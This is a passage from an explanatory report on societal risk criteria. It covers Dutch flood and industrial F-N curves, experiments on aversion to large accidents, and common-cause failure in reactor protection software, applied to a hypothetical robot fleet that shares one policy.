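Here P is the yearly probability that the ring floods and μ is the average number of deaths if it does. They took P from a government study that assumed the dikes met the legal standards. To estimate μ, they multiplied the ring's population by the share in the flooded part, the share of those people who would not get out in time, and the share of those left behind who would die. They set the last share at 1% on the coast, where floods come with little warning, 0.5% along the rivers, and 0.7% where both sea and river threaten. For South Holland, one of the three areas with a detailed curve, the formula's standard deviation was within 2.6% of the detailed result.

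To compare the rings, they calculated the lowest line C/n² that each ring's curve would satisfy. These are the four highest values.

| Dike ring | Chance of flooding per year | Expected deaths in a flood | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJsselmonde | 1 in 4,000 | 1,341 | 150 |
| South Holland | 1 in 10,000 | 1,566 | 103 |
| Island of Dordrecht | 1 in 2,000 | 393 | 39 |
| West Brabant | 1 in 2,800 | 452 | 39 |

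(Putting the printed probabilities and death tolls into the formula gives about 243 for IJsselmonde and 133 for South Holland, while the other six of the eight rings that the article lists agree to within 8%. The order of the top two is the same either way.)

All of these rings are far above the 0.11 in TU Delft's example, and IJsselmonde's C is 150,000 times the constant for a chemical plant. The eight listed rings would also break the committee's national rule, which allows a total of 10 when β is 0.1. From the article's figures, we calculate about 1.5 expected deaths a year for the eight rings, and a kσ of about 139 if they flood independently. If they tended to flood together, kσ could be as high as 359.

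To get a national curve, Jonkman and colleagues first assumed that no two rings ever flood at once. The national frequency at each number of deaths is then the sum of the rings' frequencies. They next divided the country into five water systems and assumed that all the rings in a system flood together. The deaths in those rings are then added together, so each system has fewer floods, each with more deaths.

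Two rings in the article, Alblasserwaard and Hoeksche Waard, show how much the choice matters. Both have a flood probability of 1 in 2,000 per year and 332 expected deaths.

| | Never flood together | Always flood together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Average deaths in a flood | 332 | 664 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of 1,000 or more deaths per year | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 9,000 |
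| Lowest C that the pair satisfies | 60 | 119 |

Joint flooding doubles C, the same factor that 1 + ρ(N_A − 1) gives for two sites with a correlation of 1.

Jonkman and colleagues found that joint flooding noticeably raised the frequency of the largest disasters nationally. Above about 500 deaths, the national curve depended mainly on the lower rivers, where storm surges and high river water both threaten densely populated rings. They call their assumption that whole systems flood together somewhat conservative and their results preliminary. No model existed at the time of how a breach in one ring affects the water level at the next, which they would have needed to estimate a realistic figure between the two extremes.

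The research raised the question of which area a flood criterion should cover. At the time, officials planned to judge each dike ring separately, because existing standards did so and strengthening a dike mostly protects the people behind it. According to the article, assessing a whole water system would properly account for floods that hit several rings at once.

In the end the government mostly relied on other measures. For most flood defences, the standards in force since January 2017 are based on a maximum individual risk and on a comparison of flood damage with the cost of stronger dikes (Westerhof, 2019). Joint flooding does not change anyone's individual risk, and it changes expected damage only if damage grows faster than the flooded area. Jongejan, who co-wrote the article, had already noted in an earlier thesis, *How safe is safe enough?* (2008), that the Dutch line for industry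 penalises large accidents, whereas the cost-benefit analyses for dikes gave every death the same weight. Jongejan did not think the two had to match, and argued that people who demand uniform societal risk criteria confuse fairness with efficiency.

### The reform of 2024

The Environment and Planning Act, which took effect on 1 January 2024, reduced the role of the F-N curve for industrial sites too. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet from the Dutch fire service's expertise centre for major-hazard sites, explains that the law no longer requires a calculated curve. Authorities work mainly with "attention areas" around an installation, where an accident could endanger the lives of people indoors. A fire attention area extends to where heat radiation falls to 10 kilowatts per square metre. For an explosion, the boundary is 35 kilowatts per square metre or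 a pressure wave of 10 kilopascals, depending on the type of explosion. For a toxic cloud, planners cut the area off at 1,500 metres when they decide on new buildings.

These boundaries depend on how far an accident's effects reach, regardless of how often such accidents happen. The limit on individual risk remains at one in a million per year. Authorities must still consider the chance that ten or more people die, but they can use the attention areas to do so instead of calculating a curve. They do not have to consider group risk at all in places that a municipality designates as risk areas for hazardous industry.

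The reasons go back to a programme that the infrastructure ministry started in 2013. According to *Procesevaluatie Programma Modernisering Omgevingsveiligheid* (2025), an evaluation by the engineering consultancy Arcadis, the ministry wanted simpler tools that would make planners think about safety while they could still change a design. It also wanted to give companies and residents more certainty about how they could use the land in future, and to protect people in ways that went beyond keeping a calculated risk acceptable.

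The reformers also wanted to use risk models for insight into possible dangers, with standard distances where possible and calculations only where they mattered. The old system had depended heavily on calculation. Results for the same plant could differ by orders of magnitude between analysts, so the government prescribed a single computer program. This made the results comparable, but as the Danish agency noted, the program used generic failure rates. A plant with extra safety measures therefore scored no better than one without them, which the reformers wanted to change.

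In a consultation on the new rules, specialists from Impuls Omgevingsveiligheid, a Dutch programme on safety around hazardous sites, objected that the rules were too vague for local authorities. The specialists proposed keeping the concept of group risk and the old line. Under their proposal, an authority could satisfy the rules inside an attention area by, for example, restricting the number of people so that group risk stayed below a tenth of the line.

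The attention areas also turned out to be large. According to a ministry note published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2023), their size and the plan to show them on public maps met resistance. After a meeting with the chemical industry's association, the state secretary at the time had the calculation method re-examined. Arcadis found that the parties began to pursue their own interests once the areas became concrete, and that the programme failed to involve ordinary citizens as intended. Arcadis's evaluation came too early to judge the effect on safety.

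Some places still use the old line. South Holland, for example, requires a group risk calculation when a development might push an installation's curve above 0.001/n². If the curve exceeds the line, the municipality must consider alternatives, such as another location or fewer people, and explain which risk remains. The national software can still produce the curve, although *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), from the public health institute RIVM, warns that the software's simplifications partly determine the result and differ from what happens in a real accident. The attention areas avoid some of that uncertainty because they need no accident frequency, which would also be hard to estimate for a software fault. But each area is drawn around a single activity, so even after the reform, the rules do not cover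 accidents at several sites at once.

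## Experiments on whether one large accident is worse than many small ones

A criterion line as steep as the Dutch one is hard to defend unless 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 deaths in 100 separate accidents. Nuclear engineers argued in the 1970s that the public sees it that way. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, trace the argument to an observation that people tolerated everyday hazards but worried about ones that could cause a disaster. But reactors differ from cars in more than the size of their accidents, so the observation doesn't show that size caused the worry. Researchers have since asked people directly, and most of the results contradict the engineers' claim.

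Analysts usually express the claim by giving an accident with n deaths a disutility of n^a. If a is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. A value above 1 means aversion to large accidents, and a value below 1 means a death counts for less when others die in the same accident. A regulator who sets the permitted frequency in inverse proportion to the disutility gets a line of slope -a, so the British line corresponds to an a of 1 and the Dutch line to an a of 2.

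With a = 2, one accident with 100 deaths is as bad as 10,000 accidents with one death each. With a = 1.2, it is as bad as 251 single-death accidents, and with a = 0.8, it is as bad as 40.

Changing the exponent a can reverse the ranking of the imaginary robot fleets A and B, which have equal expected deaths. Fleet A's accidents each kill one person, so its expected disutility is 0.01 a year for any a. Fleet B has a shared fault that occurs once in 1,000 years and kills ten people on average. Its expected disutility is 0.11 a year with a = 2, eleven times fleet A's. With a = 0.84, a value from one of the experiments below, it is only about 0.007, or about 30% less than fleet A's.

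### What passengers and the public preferred

After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground commissioned research on how much it should spend on safety. About half of all deaths on the Underground could be expected to occur in accidents that killed ten or more people, so a premium for preventing large accidents would have made a big difference to that spending. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) reported the results. For the main study, researchers held 30 discussion groups in early 1994 with people who used both the Underground and cars (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013, *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*).

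The researchers first asked people whether they agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Of the 222 who answered, 67% disagreed and 20% agreed. The researchers then offered two safety schemes of equal cost, one for large accidents and one for small accidents, each of which would prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years. This time, 46% chose the scheme for small accidents, 23% chose the one for large accidents, and 31% thought them equally good. Those with a preference also said how many small accidents the small-accident scheme would have to prevent for the two schemes to be equally good.

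On average, these respondents valued preventing a death in a large accident at 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. The researchers later decided that this was the wrong kind of average, because opposite views don't cancel out. If half of a group thinks a death in a large accident is twice as bad and the other half thinks it is half as bad, the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25 rather than 1. The revised method gives each person's more highly valued option a score of 1 and the other option the matching fraction, then divides the average score for large accidents by the average score for small ones. With that method, the ratio fell to 0.79.

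Some participants doubted that money could do much about large accidents, because each one has a unique and unpredictable cause. This doubt may have influenced their choice between the schemes, even though it is unrelated to how bad the deaths are and the question stated that both schemes would work.

A real disaster hardly changed such views. In a 1998 study of 130 people, 20% thought that the possibility of large accidents was a reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. Two trains then collided at Ladbroke Grove, near Paddington station, and 31 people died. When researchers repeated the study with 150 people, many of them regular rail users, 23% agreed.

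Two larger surveys in 2006, by contrast, found that people gave slightly more weight to preventing deaths in large accidents. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, interviewed 1,033 people at home and surveyed 1,957 online about different ways of preventing ten rail deaths. Participants valued preventing a death in a large collision caused by a signal failure 1.18 times as much as preventing a death in a single-fatality accident. For a large accident with a fire in a tunnel, the ratio was 1.11.

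The lowest value of a, 0.84, comes from an experiment on road accidents. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, inferred it from participants' choices between options that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people died. Afterwards, participants said planners should be held accountable for a series of small accidents, but attributed rare large ones to chance.

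We can compare these results by converting each ratio to a value of a. If preventing a death in an accident that kills n people is worth r times as much as preventing a death in an accident that kills one, then n^(a − 1) = r. The conversion below assumes that the small accidents kill one person each and the large ones kill about 27 on the Underground and 10 on the railway.

| Source | a | Single deaths that are as bad as one accident with ten deaths |
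|---|---|---|
| Rheinberger, road accidents | 0.84 | 6.9 |
| Jones-Lee and Loomes, Underground, revised method | 0.93 | 8.5 |
| No preference either way | 1 | 10 |
| Covey and colleagues, fire in a tunnel | 1.05 | 11.1 |
| Covey and colleagues, signal failure | 1.07 | 11.8 |
| Dutch criterion line | 2 | 100 |

The exponent is above 1 in some experiments and below 1 in others, but it is not close to 2 in any of them. The experiments also involve fairly small accidents, so they are weak evidence about accidents that kill hundreds.

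### How much the answers depend on the question

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of this kind. They classify 13 as showing a preference for the riskier or more concentrated option, three as showing aversion to it and three as mixed. All of the studies use hypothetical choices about strangers' deaths, which few people have any practice making. The count also gives every study the same weight, although some provide little evidence about large accidents.

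In one of the 13, Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to imagine 100 islanders who each had a 15% chance of dying from a disease. There was enough serum to cut everyone's risk to 10%, or to cut it to 5% for the 50 northerners and leave the 50 southerners at 15%. Both options have ten expected deaths, and all but one participant chose to share the serum equally. This counts as accepting catastrophe because equal shares give a slightly wider spread of possible death tolls, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths instead of 2.96. Across Keller and Sarin's questions, people nearly always chose the option they considered fairer, so the experiment shows mainly that they like equal risks.

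Answers also change easily with the wording of the question, which makes them a poor basis for choosing an exponent. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme leaves exactly 400 dead, while the other has a one in three chance that nobody dies and a two in three chance that all 600 do. When the outcomes were described as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when the same outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome. Druckman later gave both the deaths and the lives saved in each option, and 43% chose the certain outcome.

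Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of single-death accidents or of accidents with 300 deaths. More than 70% chose the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut the expected number of deaths by 10%. Rather than conclude that *a* should be below 1, they argued that no function of the number of deaths can describe an accident's effect on society, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble.

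The clearest signs of aversion to large accidents come from studies of officials and of nuclear power. Hubert and colleagues asked 22 senior French administrators how likely an accident with 100 or 1,000 deaths would have to be to seem as bad as a one in ten chance of an accident with ten deaths, and found strong aversion. Rheinberger and Treich caution that these administrators were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind. In Sweden, Carlsson and colleagues found that the public would rather prevent frequent single deaths than large accidents, while about 40% of administrators favored each option. Itaoka and colleagues found that people who considered nuclear accidents paid more attention to the possible death toll than to its probability.

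Newer experiments have not settled the matter. In *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023) asked students to judge risks to other people's health. The students were averse to risk in the total health loss, which gives some support for a steeper F-N criterion line. They also disliked giving some people a higher risk than others.

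*Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2026) reports an experiment with real money. Each of the 91 participants, mostly students in Rome, had €20 and a 5% chance of losing it all. In one version the computer made a separate draw for each person, and in the other a single draw decided whether everybody lost. Participants stated the most they would pay to remove their own risk. The average was €2.21 with separate draws and €1.92 with a shared draw, although each person's risk was the same in both versions.

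The participants' own money was at stake, so the experiment does not show how they would compare death tolls on behalf of a society. It does suggest a problem for regulators who set safety budgets by asking people what they would pay, because people might offer less for protection from a shared fault than for protection from independent failures with the same individual risk.

### Should a regulator pay more to prevent large accidents?

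The main argument against a premium is that the same money could save more lives elsewhere. In 1994 British Rail valued preventing a death at £2 million where a risk affected many people who had little control over it, and at £715,330 where passengers or workers had substantial control, as in single-death accidents on platforms. It based the higher figure on the judgement of safety experts. A project that only just justified its cost at the higher value would spend £2 million per death it was expected to prevent. That money would have prevented 2.8 deaths in the other accidents if projects were available at £715,330 per death. In 2003, after the public had shown little interest in the distinction, the rail industry adopted the road figure for all accidents.

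The argument is strongest when one organisation controls the budgets for preventing both large and small accidents, as British Rail did. If a regulator excuses a robot company from work on shared faults, the company doesn't have to spend the savings on preventing other deaths. Within the company, though, looking for a rare shared fault takes engineers' time away from ordinary collisions, which may kill more people.

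The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for giving extra weight to large losses of life, using an example of three environmental problems. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has an even chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum, so it treats the three as equal, with 200 expected deaths each. Sunstein would deal with the first problem first, because losing about two thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. That is persuasive when a society might not survive, but it gives no reason to weight one accident that kills ten people differently from ten accidents that kill one person each.

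Fairness can even favour the larger accident. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which has an unknown defect. Each person has a one in four chance of dying however the family divides itself. If they fly together, they either all live or all die, and almost nobody is left to grieve. Similarly, someone who dislikes unequal outcomes may prefer a coin toss that kills either both of two people or neither to one that always kills exactly one.

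In 1980, Ralph Keeney described a mathematical conflict between fairness and avoiding large accidents. If people's risks are independent and the expected number of deaths is fixed, making the risks more equal widens the spread of possible death tolls, as in the example of the islanders' serum. A regulator who wants a narrow spread would therefore have to concentrate the risk on a few people.

Much of this conflict disappears for a robot fleet because Keeney's result assumes independent risks. Fleets A and B expose everyone to the same individual risk, but their death tolls have very different spreads. Making failures less correlated can narrow the spread without putting anyone at a disadvantage. Schelling's argument gives little reason to keep the correlation, since ten strangers killed in ten cities leave ten bereaved families even if the same fault killed them all.

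### One fault, ten deaths, ten cities

People who want to give large accidents extra weight have several reasons, and only some apply to a shared fault that kills ten people in ten cities over three months.

Concern about a community's ability to recover does not apply when a fleet-wide failure kills one person in each city. It is less clear whether dread applies. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that dread may explain why people were averse to large nuclear accidents but not to large road accidents, since drivers feel they have some control. Bystanders have little control over a robot, so they may well dread it. But they could dread a robot with an isolated fault just as much as one with a fault shared across the fleet. Jones-Lee and Spackman also report that although people dread rail accidents considerably more than road accidents, they are hardly more willing to pay for rail safety.

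A preference about death counts applies to a fleet-wide robot failure only if one groups the deaths by the fault that caused them. Rheinberger and Treich's definition of a catastrophic risk would allow this, because it compares possible death tolls regardless of whether the victims share a cause, a place or a moment. Participants in the experiments may not have grouped deaths this way. Those asked about the Underground compared one accident with separate accidents, and most people would call ten deaths in ten cities separate accidents. None of the questions above compares ten deaths from one cause with ten deaths from ten causes, the comparison a robot regulator needs.

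Loss of trust in an institution does apply, because one developer released the policy to all ten cities and perhaps one regulator approved it. Rheinberger's participants held planners more accountable for repeated small accidents than for a rare large one, so the public might judge this developer more harshly than one whose robots killed ten people in a single rare accident.

The reason for giving an accident extra weight that best fits robot fleets is that it can be a signal that a hazard is out of control, as Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued. When a robot causes a death, we may learn a lot about every other robot that shares its policy, whereas a death caused by a human driver teaches us little about other drivers. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that the policy contains a fault that would kill ten people a year across the fleet, and they expect 0.01 deaths a year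 without it. On any given day, a death is about 1,000 times more likely if the fault exists. After the first death, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the fault from 1% to about 91%. If nobody acts, the expected number of deaths over the following year rises from 0.11 to about nine.

A larger exponent is a poor way to account for the first death being a warning. If the expected toll already includes the later deaths, adding a premium for the warning counts them twice. The function n^a also gives the same result for ten deaths within a minute and ten deaths over three months, although the developer had nine warnings before the last death only in the second case.

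## Reactor protection software: putting a number on common-cause failure

Comparing a system with a criterion line requires an estimate of how often its accidents will happen. This is especially hard to estimate for a shared fault, which can stay hidden for years. Nuclear engineers faced this problem when they began putting software into reactor protection systems, which detect dangerous conditions and shut the reactor down. A protection system spends nearly all its time waiting, so engineers measure its reliability as the probability that it fails when it is needed.

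Reactors have several protection channels, each with its own sensors and electronics. In a common arrangement of four channels, the reactor shuts down if any two signal that it should. If one channel is out of service for maintenance and another breaks down, the remaining two can still shut the reactor down. A single faulty channel also can't cause a shutdown by mistake. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) that no single random failure should be able to disable a safety function.

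Extra channels work well against a worn-out component, because the same component in the other channels is probably still sound, but they do little against a software error. All four channels measure the same reactor, so their programs receive nearly the same numbers at nearly the same time. If the programs are identical and mishandle a certain combination of pressure and temperature, all four fail on the same demand. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, therefore treats the benefit of running the same software in several channels as limited and hard to prove.

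### The beta factor

Suppose a channel fails on a fraction p of demands, a share β of those failures (the beta factor) strikes every channel, and any one of n channels is enough to shut the reactor down. The probability that all n fail is then about

βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

With p at 1 in 1,000, this gives the following results.

| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
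| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 10,000 |

With a β of 0.1, adding a second channel makes the system ten times less likely to fail, but adding a third and fourth lowers the probability of failure by less than a further 1%. A designer who assumed that the channels fail independently would underestimate the four-channel system's probability of failure by a factor of 100 million.

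Software puts a lower limit on β. If software errors cause one in ten of a channel's failures and hardware faults cause the rest, β is at least 0.1, however independent the hardware is, because each software error affects every channel. More reliable hardware raises β, because software errors then cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

The right value is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare. The British gas engineers' institution, IGEM, notes that the basic model applies to a pair of redundant items. It describes the values used for larger groups as conjecture without empirical data, and nobody has better data for groups of 10,000 robots.

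### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If identical programs fail together, one remedy is to have separate teams write a different program for each channel. Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, promoted this idea from the late 1970s under the name N-version programming. The system uses the answer that a majority of the channels produce. Reliability calculations for these systems usually assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

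In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption by asking 27 students at two American universities to write the same program from one specification. The program had to examine simulated radar reflections, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

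Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if the versions had failed independently at their individual rates. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected, and eight failed together on two inputs.

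Some joint failures occurred because different programmers made the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because a computer stores only a limited number of digits. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, considered only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. One version failed 231 times because of this mistake and another only 37 times, but the first failed whenever the second did. Other joint failures came from seemingly unrelated mistakes in different parts of the programs that affected the same inputs.

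### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several former students objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They said that the programs were casual classroom work, that the 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small, since one version needed only 327 lines. In their own later experiment with six versions, they had found 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

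In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that the UCLA team had counted the wrong thing, because a voting system is defeated when several versions fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical. The UCLA team had not tested for that. Its specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to write different programs.

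Their best evidence was a second experiment, led by NASA and described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It tested 20 programs, written by a method close to UCLA's, on 921,000 inputs. The group, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently.

The critics were probably right that 200 tests were too few. A program that fails on 9,656 inputs in a million has about a one in seven chance of passing 200 tests of the same kind, so longer testing would have caught the worst version. But it may not have prevented the joint failures. In an experiment with eight versions, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused versions to fail together. People who overlook a special case when writing a program may also overlook it when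 writing the tests.

Researchers also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that the system also fails if it produces no majority answer. The right definition depends on whether the machine has a safe response when the versions' results differ. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed. A reactor can similarly shut down, but an aircraft's flight controls have to keep working.

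Knight and Leveson found that the versions written for this problem did not fail independently, but they said the result might not extend to other programs. They did not conclude that diversity is useless. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest in diversity has revived now that AI can write many versions cheaply, although AI models may share errors as human programmers do.

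### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

In 1985 David Eckhardt and L. D. Lee had published a model that explains such results without any contact between the programmers. They assumed that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a version, picked at random from all those that programmers might write, fails on input x. For any given input, two separately written versions fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs the system will meet gives

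- P(one version fails) = E[θ]
- P(two versions both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If two versions failed independently, the probability of both failing would be E[θ]² alone. Variance is never negative, so on average they fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, and that each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and no chance of failing on an easy one. A single version then fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs. Two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. The pair behaves as if β were 0.1, even though the programmers shared only the problem they were solving.

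Exact copies of one program are the extreme case. A program either fails on a given input or does not, so θ(x) is always 1 or 0, and squaring it changes nothing. E[θ²] therefore equals E[θ], so the probability that two copies, or 10,000, all fail together is the same as the probability that one fails. Copies of a policy that chooses its actions partly at random fail together slightly less often, because θ(x) can then lie between 0 and 1.

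This applies only when the copies receive the same input. Reactor channels receive nearly the same input, but robots in different cities usually don't. We can calculate how much this difference matters from Knight and Leveson's published failure counts.

| Pair of programs | Average joint failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| Copies of one version, same input | 702 |
| Different versions, same input | 13 |
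| Copies of one version, different inputs | 3.9 |
| Different versions, different inputs | 0.36 |

In this experiment, using two different versions instead of two copies reduced joint failures on the same input by a factor of 54. Diversity therefore helped a great deal, but far less than the factor of about 1,900 that a designer would expect from multiplying the two failure rates, which assumes that the versions fail independently.

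The third row is closest to a robot fleet on an ordinary day. Even on unrelated inputs, copies of one version fail together about 11 times as often as different versions do, because if the chosen version is bad, every copy is bad. Nearly 90% of the 3.9 comes from the worst of the 27 versions. A developer who could reliably avoid releasing the worst candidate would remove most of this correlation, but the first row would still apply when the whole fleet meets the same trigger, such as a date that the software mishandles.

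### Limits on what a British designer may claim

ONR deals with the lack of data by limiting how much reliability a designer may claim. For a simple system with redundant equipment, its 2014 principles allow a claim of no better than one common-cause failure in 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the best figure that current data and methods can support, though it would consider a better one in exceptional circumstances. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. If a reactor needs more reliability than the limit allows, its designers should provide at least two independent safety measures.

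The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts no reliability claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for any single computer-based safety system. Designers may only claim even lower reliability for systems that perform less important functions.

| Role of the safety function | Usual claim for a computer-based system | Best claim with strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Principal role in nuclear safety | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
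| Significant contribution | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other contribution | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

ONR accepts even these figures only with a robust justification. Without one, it assumes that a computer-based system may fail on about three demands in ten. To claim a lower failure rate, the operator must show that the developers followed strict standards throughout, and people independent of the supplier must examine the finished software. ONR also warns inspectors about operators who add up small claims for several less rigorous computer systems. Together, such systems should count for no more than a tenfold reduction in risk, because they may share undetected faults.

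ONR recommends statistical testing as further evidence. A system that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands passes n random tests with probability (1 − 0.0001)^n, which falls to 1% at about 46,000 tests. If the system passes that many without a failure, the operator can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. The tests must reflect the demands the system will meet in service, and each must start with the system in the same state. If the system fails a test, the developer must correct the fault and test the new version. At one test a minute, 46,000 tests take 32 days. Showing a failure probability of 1 in 10 million in the same way would take about 88 years.

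Every update to a learned policy would restart the count. The method also suits only systems that act on demand, as ONR points out, whereas a robot's policy acts continuously. A robot's emergency stop would be a better candidate.

Such a limit restricts the reliability credited to a system but not its actual risk. It prevents developers from using an optimistic value of β to claim that a system of four identical channels fails only once in a trillion demands. But software that really fails once in a million demands gets no more credit than software that fails once in 10,000, so developers have less reason to improve their software. ONR's figures also rest on judgement about nuclear equipment, so a regulator of robots could adopt the method more easily than the figures.

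ONR may soon drop the general limit of 1 in 100,000. The consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) keeps the principle that common-cause failure limits reliability, however many redundant channels there are, but gives no number. ONR (2026) says it moved detail out of the principles to make them shorter and clearer, and planned to publish the final text by the end of the year. The limit for computer-based systems is in the separate guide for inspectors.

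### Sizewell B and the simple backup

The protection at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor, had to fail on no more than 1 in 10 million demands, which was far more reliability than one computer could offer. According to ONR, justifying that figure was a major issue during the plant's design and construction. The solution was to combine a primary system, typically claimed to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, with a secondary system claimed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10 million.

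The multiplication is valid only if the demands that defeat the primary system are no harder than average for the secondary one. Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning extends to two channels, A and B, built by different methods:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both channels. If Sizewell B's secondary system failed on 1 in 100 of the demands on which the primary failed, instead of 1 in 10,000, the combined probability of failure would be 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the requirement. Testing could not rule this out, because the primary system would fail too rarely for engineers to measure how often the secondary failed with it.

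The case for Sizewell B therefore relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. The secondary system has no software, so it cannot share the primary system's programming errors, and engineers can examine its design much more completely. The two systems could still share a fault in their specifications, for instance if the designers of both overlooked the same kind of accident.

ONR still considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent. Where a function needs a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 and its failure could release a large amount of radioactive material, ONR expects a simple hardware backup. It may accept two diverse computer systems instead, as a special case, if the operator examines every factor that could make them fail together, applies the relevant research and precedents, and obtains an independent assessment.

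Diversity has a different effect in a robot fleet because one robot can injure somebody by itself, whereas a reactor loses its protection only if every channel fails. In the imaginary fleet B, a shared fault acts once in 1,000 years and kills ten people on average. Suppose the owner gives half of the 10,000 robots a second policy with an equally dangerous fault of its own, and the two faults never act together. Accidents now happen twice as often and kill five people on average, so the expected toll is still 0.01 deaths a year. The frequency of accidents with ten or more deaths falls from 0.00054 to about 0.00006 per year, which is still six times what the Dutch criterion line permits. The improvement is smaller if the same situations are hard for both policies.

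A closer equivalent of Sizewell B's secondary system would be a simple device on each robot that limits its force or speed without using the policy. If the device failed to prevent harm in 1 in 1,000 of the cases where the policy made a fatal mistake, it would cut expected deaths by a factor of 1,000. But every robot would carry the same device, so its designer would also have to consider common-cause failure.

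### The American policy since 2023

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) policy on digital common-cause failure requires applicants to analyse what would happen if the software failed in every channel, but it puts no number on software reliability. A 1993 policy had emphasised diverse equipment. In August 2022 the NRC's chief of operations asked the commissioners to let applicants also use risk estimates, even to justify a design with no diverse automatic backup (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The commissioners approved an expanded policy on 25 May 2023, and the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) tells staff how to review applications.

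NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* requires an applicant to analyse each common-cause failure the digital system could suffer. The applicant can use a risk assessment, realistic calculations of how the plant would cope if the failure coincided with each accident in its safety analysis, or both. The analysis must show that the failure is reasonably prevented, that its effects are mitigated, or that it does not contribute significantly to risk.

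The NRC still accepts diverse equipment as a remedy. The backup may perform a different function from the system it replaces. It doesn't have to meet the standards for safety equipment if its quality is good enough for the job, and an operator may start it by hand if there is enough time. The applicant must document why the same fault is unlikely to disable the backup. The NRC also accepts other design techniques if the applicant justifies them in proportion to the risk. If the failure is significant and the applicant doesn't show that these techniques are adequate, it must provide a diverse backup.

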